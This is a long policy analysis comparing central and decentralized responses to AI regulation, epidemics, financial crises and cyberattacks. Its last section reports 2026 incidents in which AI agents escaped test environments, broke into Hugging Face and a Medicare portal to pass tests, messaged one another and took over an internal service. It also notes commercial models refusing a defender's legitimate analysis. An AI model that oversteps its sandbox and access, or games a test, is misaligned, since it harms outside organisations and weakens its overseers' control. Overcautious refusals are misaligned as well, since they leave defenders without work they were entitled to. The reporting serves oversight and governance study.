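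In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard for AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, and would still decide where companies build data centres and which AI tools their own agencies use. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the framework quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's original Act where the two conflict. EPIC argues that the Commission has no authority to override state law.

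The June federal draft combined both aims. For three years, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI systems but kept the power to regulate how people use them. In exchange, developers would have faced audits twice a year, which neither California nor New York requires. A national rule can override the states and still be stricter than most of what it replaces. The draft's main disadvantage was that if a new danger had appeared in the second year, no state could have responded. Unless Congress renewed them, the audits, the transparency duties and the freeze on state rules would all have expired together, and authority over development would have returned to the states with no federal audits in place.

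The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, has a narrower ban on state action. Lori Trahan's proposed rewrite would replace that ban with a federal minimum that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones. She may proceed without her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes.

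Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a presidential veto, so a stalemate is quite likely. If Congress fails to agree, existing state laws remain in force, so the reversion rule here favours states that want stricter rules.

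### Three joint texts from the autumn of 2026

American companies, a group of governments and a group of UN members each produced a joint text on AI safety within seven weeks.

| | Statement at the United Nations | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 September | 29 September | 9 November |
| Governments | 20, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
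| Companies | None | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Main content | Explore creating an international institution | Internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight | Independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when they go wrong |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None | None |

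*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The text also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

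Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The accord calls for audits but sets no minimum for how demanding they are, so one company could keep its promise with a thorough audit every month and another with a brief one every year. On paper, that makes the accord weaker than the June draft, which had licensed auditors and daily penalties.

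The Paris call contains more specific promises. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems when things go wrong. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* explains that the signatories plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

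News reports disagree about who signed in Paris. Global News includes Japan among the governments, and Libnanews counts seven companies. The fullest list, in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), comes from the Canadian prime minister's office and has six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. None of these lists includes the governments of the United States and China, Google or Meta.

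In February 2025, 61 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on AI at a summit in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. That text, the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sets broad priorities, such as making AI accessible, ethical, safe and sustainable. About ten times as many governments signed these general aims as signed the specific promises of 2026, which is consistent with the finding on quantified targets. The comparison is provisional because the newer text is still open for signature. Diluting a text also has limits, since even this vaguer one did not win over the United States.

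The statement at the United Nations makes the boldest proposal but uses the weakest wording. Its 20 signatories want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio* that on the same day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI. Such an institution could work without American membership, but it could not verify much about models that American companies run in the United States.

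### Delay by a central legislator

The European Union is a partial test of whether a central legislator avoids weak policy. Its AI Act binds all 27 member states, so no government can undercut the others. The original text imposed extensive duties on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. EU legislators have since postponed these duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The main official reason was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

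A delay of 12 to 16 months is a milder dilution than California's because it leaves the duties in place. But it applies to 27 countries, while Colorado's retreat affected only Colorado. The delay is only a partial test of central authority because the EU is not a unitary government, and the delay needed the support of most national governments as well as the Parliament. Defenders of polycentric governance can fairly conclude that a central law is not necessarily strict, but not that a truly unitary authority would have delayed too.

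### Promises that companies make alone

Companies can also adopt safety rules without anyone's consent. Anthropic had pledged to pause developing its models if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did, but it removed this pledge in February 2026. Later that year it committed to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

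An invented example shows why one promise might fail and the other spread. Suppose a pause is worth 4 to a company because it lowers the risk of a disaster, but costs 10 in lost business if rivals carry on and only 2 if they pause too. The company will pause only if it expects the others to. Suppose also that admitting evaluators is worth 2 and costs 1, whatever rivals do. Every company will accept evaluators, and their matching choices will look like cooperation even though each would have done the same alone.

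The removal of the pause pledge is therefore the best example among AI policies of rivalry between centres weakening a rule. Nobody vetoed the pledge, and a government that could order every developer to pause would remove most of the disadvantage of keeping it. The commitments on evaluators show that companies can also follow one another in raising standards, but so far on a measure that burdens them much less than a pause would.

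### Many centres or too little support

Shared rules can be weak because there are many centres or because the people in charge have little desire for strict ones. The two causes call for different remedies. A central authority would adopt a stricter rule only if the number of centres were the problem. If the problem were a lack of support, it would adopt the same weak rule and apply it everywhere.

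Decisions that need nobody else's consent help to tell these explanations apart. Newsom could have signed SB 1047, and Hochul the RAISE Act as it stood, without any other state's permission. Low support among those with power over the decision explains their choices more simply than the number of centres does. The same applies to the American position abroad. The United States refused both Paris texts but signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains for AI with nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*, so it can evidently agree with other governments when it supports the purpose.

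The company agreements suggest the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris call. In Paris, without Google and Meta, they promised to shut down systems that go wrong, but none of the accord's four layers includes that promise. A reluctant signatory may have kept it out of the accord, as Underdal's law would predict. It is equally possible that the American government, which sponsored the accord, did not ask for it.

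Competition between centres can itself lower support for shared rules. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that a patchwork of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", the Los Angeles Times reports. An American government with no foreign rival might be more willing to regulate. Merging the 50 states into one regulator would not remove this competitive pressure, because the rival is another country.

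The election of November 2026 changed political support without changing the number of decision-making centres. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and that Democrats took full control of six more state governments. If those states adopt laws as strict as SB 1047 in 2027, while the federal government and foreign rivals don't change, low support will look like the better explanation for the weak laws of 2025. If their governors also sign only what California and New York already require, the fear of losing AI companies to other states will deserve more weight as an explanation than it has had so far.

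## Which acted faster in past epidemics, financial crises and cyberattacks

A slow response, like a weak rule, can have causes other than the number of centres, but dates show when the delays occurred. Response times in the table run from the first warning that an official body received or published to the first main measure, whether or not that measure worked. They exclude the days before anyone noticed the hazard.

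| Case | First warning | Decision | Action | Who had authority | Warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Wuhan | 27 December 2019: a hospital reports unusual pneumonia | 22 January 2020 | 23 January: city closed off | Chinese central government | 27 days |
| US test for COVID-19 | 11 January 2020: virus genome published | Mid-January | Late February: working kit | Two federal agencies | Nearly 7 weeks |
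| US stay-at-home orders | 20 January 2020: first US case | 16 March to 6 April | 17 March to 7 April | Counties and states | 57 to 78 days |
| Ebola alert | 23 March 2014: outbreak notice | 8 August | Same day | Head of the World Health Organization | 138 days |
| COVID-19 alert | 31 December 2019: Wuhan's public notice | 30 January 2020 | Same day | Head of the World Health Organization | 30 days |
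| Loans to Greece | 20 October 2009: true deficit revealed | 2 May 2010 | 18 May: first payment | Euro-area governments, unanimously | 210 days |
| First central bank purchases of euro-area bonds | 20 October 2009 | 9 May 2010 | 10 May | European Central Bank, by majority | 202 days |
| Offer of unlimited purchases | 20 October 2009 | 26 July 2012, in a speech | 6 September: terms published | European Central Bank, by majority | 1,052 days |
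| Stopping the WannaCry worm | 12 May 2017, morning | Same day | Same day | Anyone who spotted the flaw | Hours |
| Patching against WannaCry | 14 March 2017: patch released | Varied | Often not done by 12 May | Each operator | Often over 59 days |

Neither polycentric nor centralized governance was reliably faster. A researcher who needed nobody's permission stopped a computer worm within hours. The European Central Bank needed no government's permission either, but took almost three years to make its most effective move. The times are also hard to compare, because a day's delay did far more harm in some of these emergencies than in others.

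### Stay-at-home orders in American states

The US federal government issued guidelines on COVID-19 but did not order people to stay at home, so the timing of stay-at-home orders depended on counties and states. A group of counties around San Francisco acted first, two days before California. South Carolina, one of the last states to issue an order, acted three weeks after those counties, and a few states never issued one.

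Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, measured how these orders affected people elsewhere. They combined location data from more than 27 million mobile devices with data on friendships among 220 million Facebook users, covering 2,502 counties from 1 March to 18 April 2020. Their main method compared changes in movement in counties that had an order with changes over the same days in counties that did not. By this measure, an order cut the number of places people visited by 6 per cent and the share of devices leaving home by 3.2 per cent.

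Holtz and colleagues then added the orders in force elsewhere, giving more weight to places with closer ties through travel or friendship. If every other state had an order, people in a given state visited 13 per cent fewer places, and the share of devices leaving home fell by 9.1 per cent. When about a third of the states with ties to a given state had orders, movement there fell as much as it did under the state's own order. To check whether people were copying their friends, they used changes in the weather and in visits to particular industries, which affect how much friends elsewhere go out. A 3 per cent fall in the number of places those friends visited led people to visit 5.6 per cent fewer places themselves.

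The effect was at least as strong when states reopened. *Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021) found that a state's own reopening increased movement by 2 to 3 per cent, while reopening by all the other states increased it by 12 to 21 per cent. A state that stayed closed could therefore lose much of the benefit of doing so. But an early order also helped states that had not yet acted, so the first states to act could do some good without waiting for the rest.

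To estimate how much is lost when states decide separately, Holtz and colleagues modelled states that each want to reduce movement by a certain amount but find restrictions burdensome. One state may impose harsher rules to make up for another's laxity. In the worst case, the combined result is 69 per cent worse than if a planner set every state's policy, measured by value in the model, not lives. The planner makes the best choice without delay, so the model estimates the benefit of perfect coordination rather than what a real federal authority would have achieved. The study measured movement, not infections, and did not control for local deaths or hospital admissions, which may have influenced the timing of the orders.

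### Which European governments acted sooner

Better evidence on speed comes from Europe, where governments with different constitutions faced the same virus within weeks of one another. In *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021) studied when up to 31 countries closed schools and imposed national lockdowns before April 2020. They measured speed mainly by how many cases a country had confirmed when it acted, and checked the results against the number of days since its first case.

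Federal countries and those with powerful regions acted later, after allowing for population. Dividing power between levels of government therefore seems to have slowed the response, which supports the critics of polycentric governance. Coalition governments, minority governments and two-chamber legislatures made no significant difference, although all of them can add people or parties able to block a decision. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that most governments used emergency measures to concentrate decisions in the executive. If so, the extra vetoes did little harm because governments could suspend them.

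Some differences in speed were unrelated to the number of centres. Governments that scored one standard deviation higher on effectiveness had almost three times as many confirmed cases when they closed schools. If cases doubled every three days, that is a delay of about five days. Countries whose people trusted one another more also acted later. Countries with a separate health ministry acted sooner, and those with a medically trained health minister closed schools sooner. Toshkov and colleagues think that capable governments may have been too confident that they could handle the outbreak later, while weaker ones knew they could not. Some Eastern European governments acted early in the spring but delayed in the autumn, so their institutions alone did not determine their speed.

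Only four of the countries were federal. Toshkov and colleagues present their results as associations, not causes. They mostly examined one factor at a time and had to assume that countries decided independently, although governments were probably copying one another.

Coordination may have mattered more when governments lifted their lockdowns. *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Ruktanonchai, Floyd et al., 2020) simulated six months of the epidemic from 4 April 2020, using Vodafone and Google data on travel. In one set of simulations, a single country ended its restrictions on 15 April while the others kept theirs for at least four more weeks. When that country was France, a second continental epidemic arrived 35 days earlier than if all countries had lifted restrictions together. Ending restrictions early in a smaller or less connected country made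 much less difference.

In another set of simulations, countries alternated between equal periods with and without lockdown. With four lockdowns of three weeks each, transmission within Europe ended in 90 per cent of simulations when all countries locked down together, but in only 5 per cent when a random half of them were locked down at any time. This large effect of timing is unsurprising because ending transmission is a weakest-link problem. The simulations left out infections from other continents, so Ruktanonchai and colleagues consider actual elimination very unlikely. The simulations also assumed that governments would follow a fixed calendar whatever the number of cases. The results show the value of acting together, which governments could do by agreeing on a common threshold, without creating a central authority.

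Evidence from smaller areas supports the same conclusion. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* estimates that weaker control of the virus in Northern Ireland led to between 7,186 and 9,611 cases in the five Irish border counties in the first year, or 26 to 35 per cent of their total. *Closed for business* finds that business shutdowns in large municipalities reduced deaths about as much in neighbouring municipalities as in their own. But once the first wave had passed in the simulations of *Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown*, closing counties individually worked better than closing all of them together. When counties used different infection levels as their triggers, both infections and days of closure increased. These results favour the intermediate position, in which many centres act separately on a trigger they have agreed in advance.

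### Central delays in Wuhan and Washington

China's response to COVID-19 shows that a strong central authority can be slow to reach a decision even if it carries it out quickly. A Wuhan hospital reported unusual pneumonia cases to the district health authorities on 27 December 2019. Three days later the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang privately warned colleagues. On 31 December the city published a notice of 27 cases but said there was no clear evidence that the disease passed between people. Police reprimanded Li on 3 January for spreading rumours. Officials did not publicly confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January. Three days later they closed off the city of 11 million people with about eight hours' notice.

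Carrying out the decision therefore took hours, while reporting the outbreak and deciding what to do took most of the 27 days. On 27 January Wuhan's mayor told state television that a local government needed authorisation before it could disclose such information. Local officials also had their own reasons to keep bad news from Beijing, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay each level of government caused. Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its restrictions one week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if three weeks earlier. These figures imply that cases doubled about every four and a half to five days.

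Independent action made some of the withheld information public. A laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January, and on 11 January its head, Zhang Yongzhen, allowed a colleague in Australia to publish the genome without official permission, which let laboratories around the world design tests. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a COVID-19 test in mid-January 2020. A CDC scientist ran the final checks on the kit on 6 February. Laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate but decided not to recall it, according to KQED's *CDC Report*, an NPR story based on an internal CDC review. The HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020) confirms that state and local laboratories soon found they could not validate the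 kits. The CDC released a working version in late February.

The audit *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that the CDC had no established process for developing test kits in an emergency, gave few resources to the laboratory in charge and left a gap in oversight. A central body's mistakes need not cause a national delay if others are free to supply the same thing, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required other laboratories to obtain emergency authorisation before they used their own tests on patients, and relaxed this rule only at the end of February 2020. The requirement applied because the health secretary had declared an emergency, so a power meant to make tests available sooner initially kept some out of use.

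About three weeks passed between the failure of the first kits and the arrival of working ones. Infections that doubled every three to four days would have grown roughly 40- to 130-fold in that time. Better tests would have shown officials how far the virus had spread, though they would not have stopped this growth by themselves. A central failure caused this delay in detection, which may help explain why states, which had the power to act, waited until mid-March.

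### The World Health Organization's emergency declarations

The World Health Organization (WHO) can warn every country at once but can't order any of them to act. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general takes advice from a committee of experts and then decides alone whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". Governments don't vote on the decision, so any delay in making it comes from the WHO, the central body.

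WHO published its first notice of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, when officials knew of 49 cases. In June, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the outbreak was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when there were more than 1,700 cases in four countries. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies.

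WHO took 30 days from the first notice to declare an emergency for COVID-19, compared with 138 for Ebola, but the shorter delay was not necessarily less harmful. Reported Ebola cases grew about 35-fold between the notice and the declaration, just over five doublings. Reported COVID-19 cases rose from 27 to about 7,800, more than eight doublings. Part of that rise reflects better testing, so true infections probably grew less than 300-fold. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend a declaration. The director-general then waited a week, during which confirmed cases rose from 581 to about 7,800.

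The earlier alarm did not bring earlier action by governments either. Several countries and the United Nations greatly expanded their help within about six weeks of the Ebola declaration, but after the COVID-19 declaration, most European governments waited until March to impose their main restrictions. An independent panel that WHO set up at its members' request called February 2020 a lost month. Wilkinson and colleagues note that WHO lacked enforcement powers and had been weakened before the pandemic. A faster declaration would have helped only if governments had been ready to act on it.

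Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. WHO's director-general can now also declare a "pandemic emergency" when a disease is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must name an authority to coordinate its implementation of the regulations, and new bodies will oversee implementation and help find funding. The new category adds a higher level of alert but does not let WHO raise the alarm earlier, because an event must first qualify as an ordinary emergency. Negotiators dropped a proposed "early action alert", although the emergency committee that was divided over COVID-19 in January 2020 had asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. WHO still cannot order countries to act, and the United States rejected the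 amendments.

### Governments and central banks in financial crises

Financial crises offer a clearer comparison because some of the bodies involved needed unanimous consent and others did not. In September 2008 the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, under a power it had held since the 1930s. Congress took until 3 October to approve a rescue fund for banks, after the House of Representatives had voted down the first version. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed of the wider response partly to existing institutions whose emergency powers let them bypass the usual vetoes. On 8 October six central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB), cut interest rates together, although none of them had authority over the others.

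Governments that acted alone were sometimes quick but created problems for others. On 30 September 2008, the Irish government guaranteed the deposits and most of the debts of its main banks after one night of talks. Savers in Britain began moving money to Irish banks, and other governments came under pressure to offer their own guarantees. The decision also left Irish taxpayers responsible for losses that the government had badly underestimated.

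The euro-area crisis began in October 2009, when a new Greek government revealed that its deficit was more than 12 per cent of national income, about twice what its predecessor had said. The other euro-area governments had to agree unanimously on any loans. They promised support in February 2010 and settled on a mechanism in March, and on 2 May they and the International Monetary Fund offered €110 billion. A week later the European Union's governments agreed on a larger rescue fund, and the ECB announced it would buy government bonds. The ECB's president had said days earlier that its council had not discussed buying bonds.

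The ECB made its first purchases 202 days after the Greek announcement, and the governments made their first payment 210 days after it, so the central authority was only eight days faster. The ECB could act by majority vote, and it did so over the public objections of the head of Germany's central bank. But European law forbids it to finance governments directly, and it did not want to relieve them of the pressure to reform. The governments had less reason to pay if the ECB might do so. The delay looks much like the waiting game, in which each player hopes another will bear the burden.

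Unanimity also slowed the expansion of the rescue fund. Leaders of the 17 euro-area countries agreed in July 2011 to give the fund new powers, but every country had to approve the change. By 11 October only Slovakia had not. Its parliament rejected the change that day and brought down the government, then approved it two days later in return for early elections. Slovakia provided about 1 per cent of the fund's guarantees. Its veto added two days to an approval process that took 12 weeks in all. The permanent fund that replaced it in 2012 can approve urgent aid with 85 per cent of the votes, so only the largest countries can still veto it.

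The ECB ended the most acute phase of the crisis when its president, Mario Draghi, promised on 26 July 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Spain's ten-year borrowing cost had exceeded 7.5 per cent that week and was below 6 per cent by mid-September. The bank's council approved that September, over one member's objection, a bond-buying plan to back the promise, and the bank has never bought a bond under it.

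This was close to a best-shot hazard, because a central bank that can create unlimited euros could calm the markets for every member. Critics of polycentric governance can point out that a central institution succeeded where bargaining governments had failed. Defenders can reply that the ECB commanded no government and acted as one independent centre among several. The response was slow on either view, since the promise came almost three years after the Greek announcement and about a year after Spain and Italy first came under severe pressure in the summer of 2011. It also followed a June summit at which governments agreed to put their banks under common supervision, which may have made the ECB more willing to act.

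### WannaCry

The WannaCry worm spread on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, encrypting files and demanding a ransom in bitcoin. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. If it had started from one machine, infections would have doubled about every 80 minutes. At that rate, they would grow more than 20-fold during a six-hour meeting.

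Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher working from his home in England, noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before it spread. He registered the address for about $10, and by the evening the spread had stopped, because each new copy of the worm shut itself down if the address answered. Hutchins had registered it to track the infection and did not know this would stop the worm. With a different program, the same step could have been useless or harmful. The case shows that one centre can act quickly without permission, but also that the result can depend heavily on luck.

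His action protected computers that the worm had not yet encrypted, but it did not repair the flaw. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. The US National Security Agency, the central body that found the flaw, had been much slower. It had used the flaw for spying for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen its tools, the *Washington Post* reported in 2017.

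Many organisations had not installed the patch. In England, the worm and the precautions against it disrupted more than a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and cost the service £92 million. In March and April, NHS Digital, the service's central technology agency, had told trusts to install the patch but had no power to compel them. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

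Stronger central powers might have helped with this, since the warning was clear and the remedy already existed. But staff could not easily update the software on some hospital equipment, and an order would not have changed that. During the attack, some trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not come early enough. The shutdowns probably limited the damage in some places and led to cancelled appointments in others that the worm might never have reached.

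One person stopped WannaCry in a day, but patching the flaw it used was left to thousands of separate operators, and many outside Britain had still not done so a year later. On 27 June 2017, more than six weeks after WannaCry, a more destructive program called NotPetya used the same flaw, though it could also spread to patched machines by stealing passwords. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at TSMC, a large Taiwanese chipmaker. Britain centralised more of its response to cyber crises after WannaCry.

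### Capacity, preparation and political will

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, and both relied on national agencies to approve tests. South Korean officials met private manufacturers a week later and authorised a company's test on 4 February, more than three weeks before the FDA relaxed its approval rule. Much of the difference came from preparation, because South Korea had created a procedure for approving tests quickly in an emergency after struggling with an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. Comparing a decentralised country with South Korea would therefore lead to a different conclusion about central authority than comparing it with the United States.

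Nigeria's response to Ebola shows how much capacity can matter. A traveller brought the disease to Lagos in July 2014, and health officials set up an emergency centre on the day they confirmed the case, more than two weeks before WHO declared an emergency. They drew on staff and methods from the country's polio programme, traced the traveller's contacts and limited the outbreak to 20 cases. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had far fewer health workers for their populations, and the disease had spread for about three months before anyone identified it.

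Political will is harder to observe, because the date on which a government acted doesn't show whether it had lacked the power, the evidence or the desire to act sooner. The ECB had the power to buy bonds for years before it offered to buy them without limit, and many American governors had the power to close businesses before they used it. The cases are also unusual because they are famous. People remember WannaCry and the faulty test kits because the harm was large, while a quick central order that stopped an outbreak at ten infections may leave little trace. A few such cases can show how each arrangement fails, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does.

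Studies of companies can compare many more decision-makers in the same crisis. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) used surveys of manufacturing firms in ten rich countries and of American factories. The surveys recorded how much power headquarters had given plant managers before the Great Recession, for example over hiring and investment. In the industries the recession hit hardest, firms that had delegated more power outperformed centralised ones. The researchers found a similar result when they measured turbulence by how often products entered and left the market. They concluded that local information becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly, and that this can outweigh the advantage of headquarters being able to force through hard decisions.

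This test is less direct because it measures growth over several years rather than response time, and nobody assigned firms their structures at random. A plant manager's poor choice also rarely endangers every other plant, whereas a country that lets a virus spread can endanger its neighbours. Headquarters could also take back the powers it had delegated, so the result supports delegating decisions within a hierarchy more directly than it supports having no hierarchy.

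## How quickly companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In several AI incidents in 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, broke into other organisations' computers during tests and research, although nobody had told them to. The developers had full authority over these systems and did not need anyone else's consent to stop them, so disagreement between decision centres cannot explain the delays. In the table, "by" before a date means that the event happened no later than that date.

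| Incident | When it happened | Detection | Notice to a government | Public disclosure | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July. OpenAI: 19–20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July. OpenAI's role: 21 July | 20 July: tests stopped. 25 July: model halted |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 15 September: portal taken offline |
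| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Pauses announced on 31 August |
| Agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute act against outsiders | 25–28 July | By 4 August | The institute is part of the government | 4 August | New safeguards described by 1 October |
| Google's test breach | May | By about 19 September | By about 19 September | About 19 September | No date given |

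### Warnings that OpenAI had before the Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. By 16 July it had shut the intruder out, begun replacing its own credentials and told law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

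OpenAI found out four days later. According to its August technical report, an alert on 19 July flagged unusual activity in its own systems. The next day, staff linked this activity to the breach, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests. OpenAI took nine days from 11 July to contain its agents, and eight of those days passed before the alert.

A count that starts with the first warning gives a different answer:

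- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents doing this and leaving messages for one another.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a security test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** After another alert, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline and closed the routes the agents had used.
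- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day, by a new route.

By this count, 55 days passed between the first unauthorised access and containment. Noticing that something was wrong took little of that time. Reporting took the longest, because the people who saw the early signs did not convey their significance to those in charge. When responders repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another. The decision on 27 June was quick but wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

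The longer count relies on hindsight, since OpenAI found no evidence that some of the activity in May was connected to the July breach. But the events of 5 July alone justified keeping the tests stopped, which would probably have prevented the breach six days later. A central authority would have needed better information about OpenAI's agents more than new powers over them, and it would have had to get that information from the same staff who underestimated the problem.

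The two companies were also slow to combine what they knew. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. When they spoke again on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the address of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. Two of the credentials OpenAI had found also matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. A shared investigator might have connected the two companies' findings sooner.

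Hugging Face benefited from having a choice of AI suppliers. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. If every model had carried the same safeguards, Hugging Face would have had to do the work by hand or wait for a provider to make an exception.

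On 27 June, the default when staff were unsure was to let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed this. Its monitoring system should now notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a pre-agreed emergency power within one company, and it makes sense because pausing a test usually does little harm. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

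### Eighty-three days before Australia heard about the Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI sent 83 days later, on 10 September. News reports usually give the delay as 84 days because they count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

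Documents released in parliament in November make it possible to divide the whole response into stages. The times below come from the timeline of those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Part of the response | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Reporting by OpenAI | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
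| Email waiting for a reader | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Checking the report and deciding what to do | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |
| Taking the portal offline | 15 September | Same day |

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found that its agent had breached an Australian government health portal only because it reviewed billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government could also have detected the breach, since it ran the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had not done so, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Two centres, the company running the agent and the government running the portal, therefore missed the breach when it happened.

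The 29 days OpenAI took to report the incident are harder to excuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also emailed its report to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day.

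News of the breach moved slowly up the Australian government. The minister's advisers heard on 17 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute on 19 September, nine days after the email. But Services Australia had already taken the portal offline on 15 September. Defenders of polycentric governance can fairly point out that the agency closest to the problem fixed it before the centre of government knew about it. Governments may also not want early publicity. The agency's head of information security, for example, planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

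The delay seems to have done little harm in this case, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had viewed patient records or kept its access. The main danger was that someone else could have found and exploited the flaw during the 88 days it remained open. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected website.

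### Breaches in tests by Anthropic, Google and the British government

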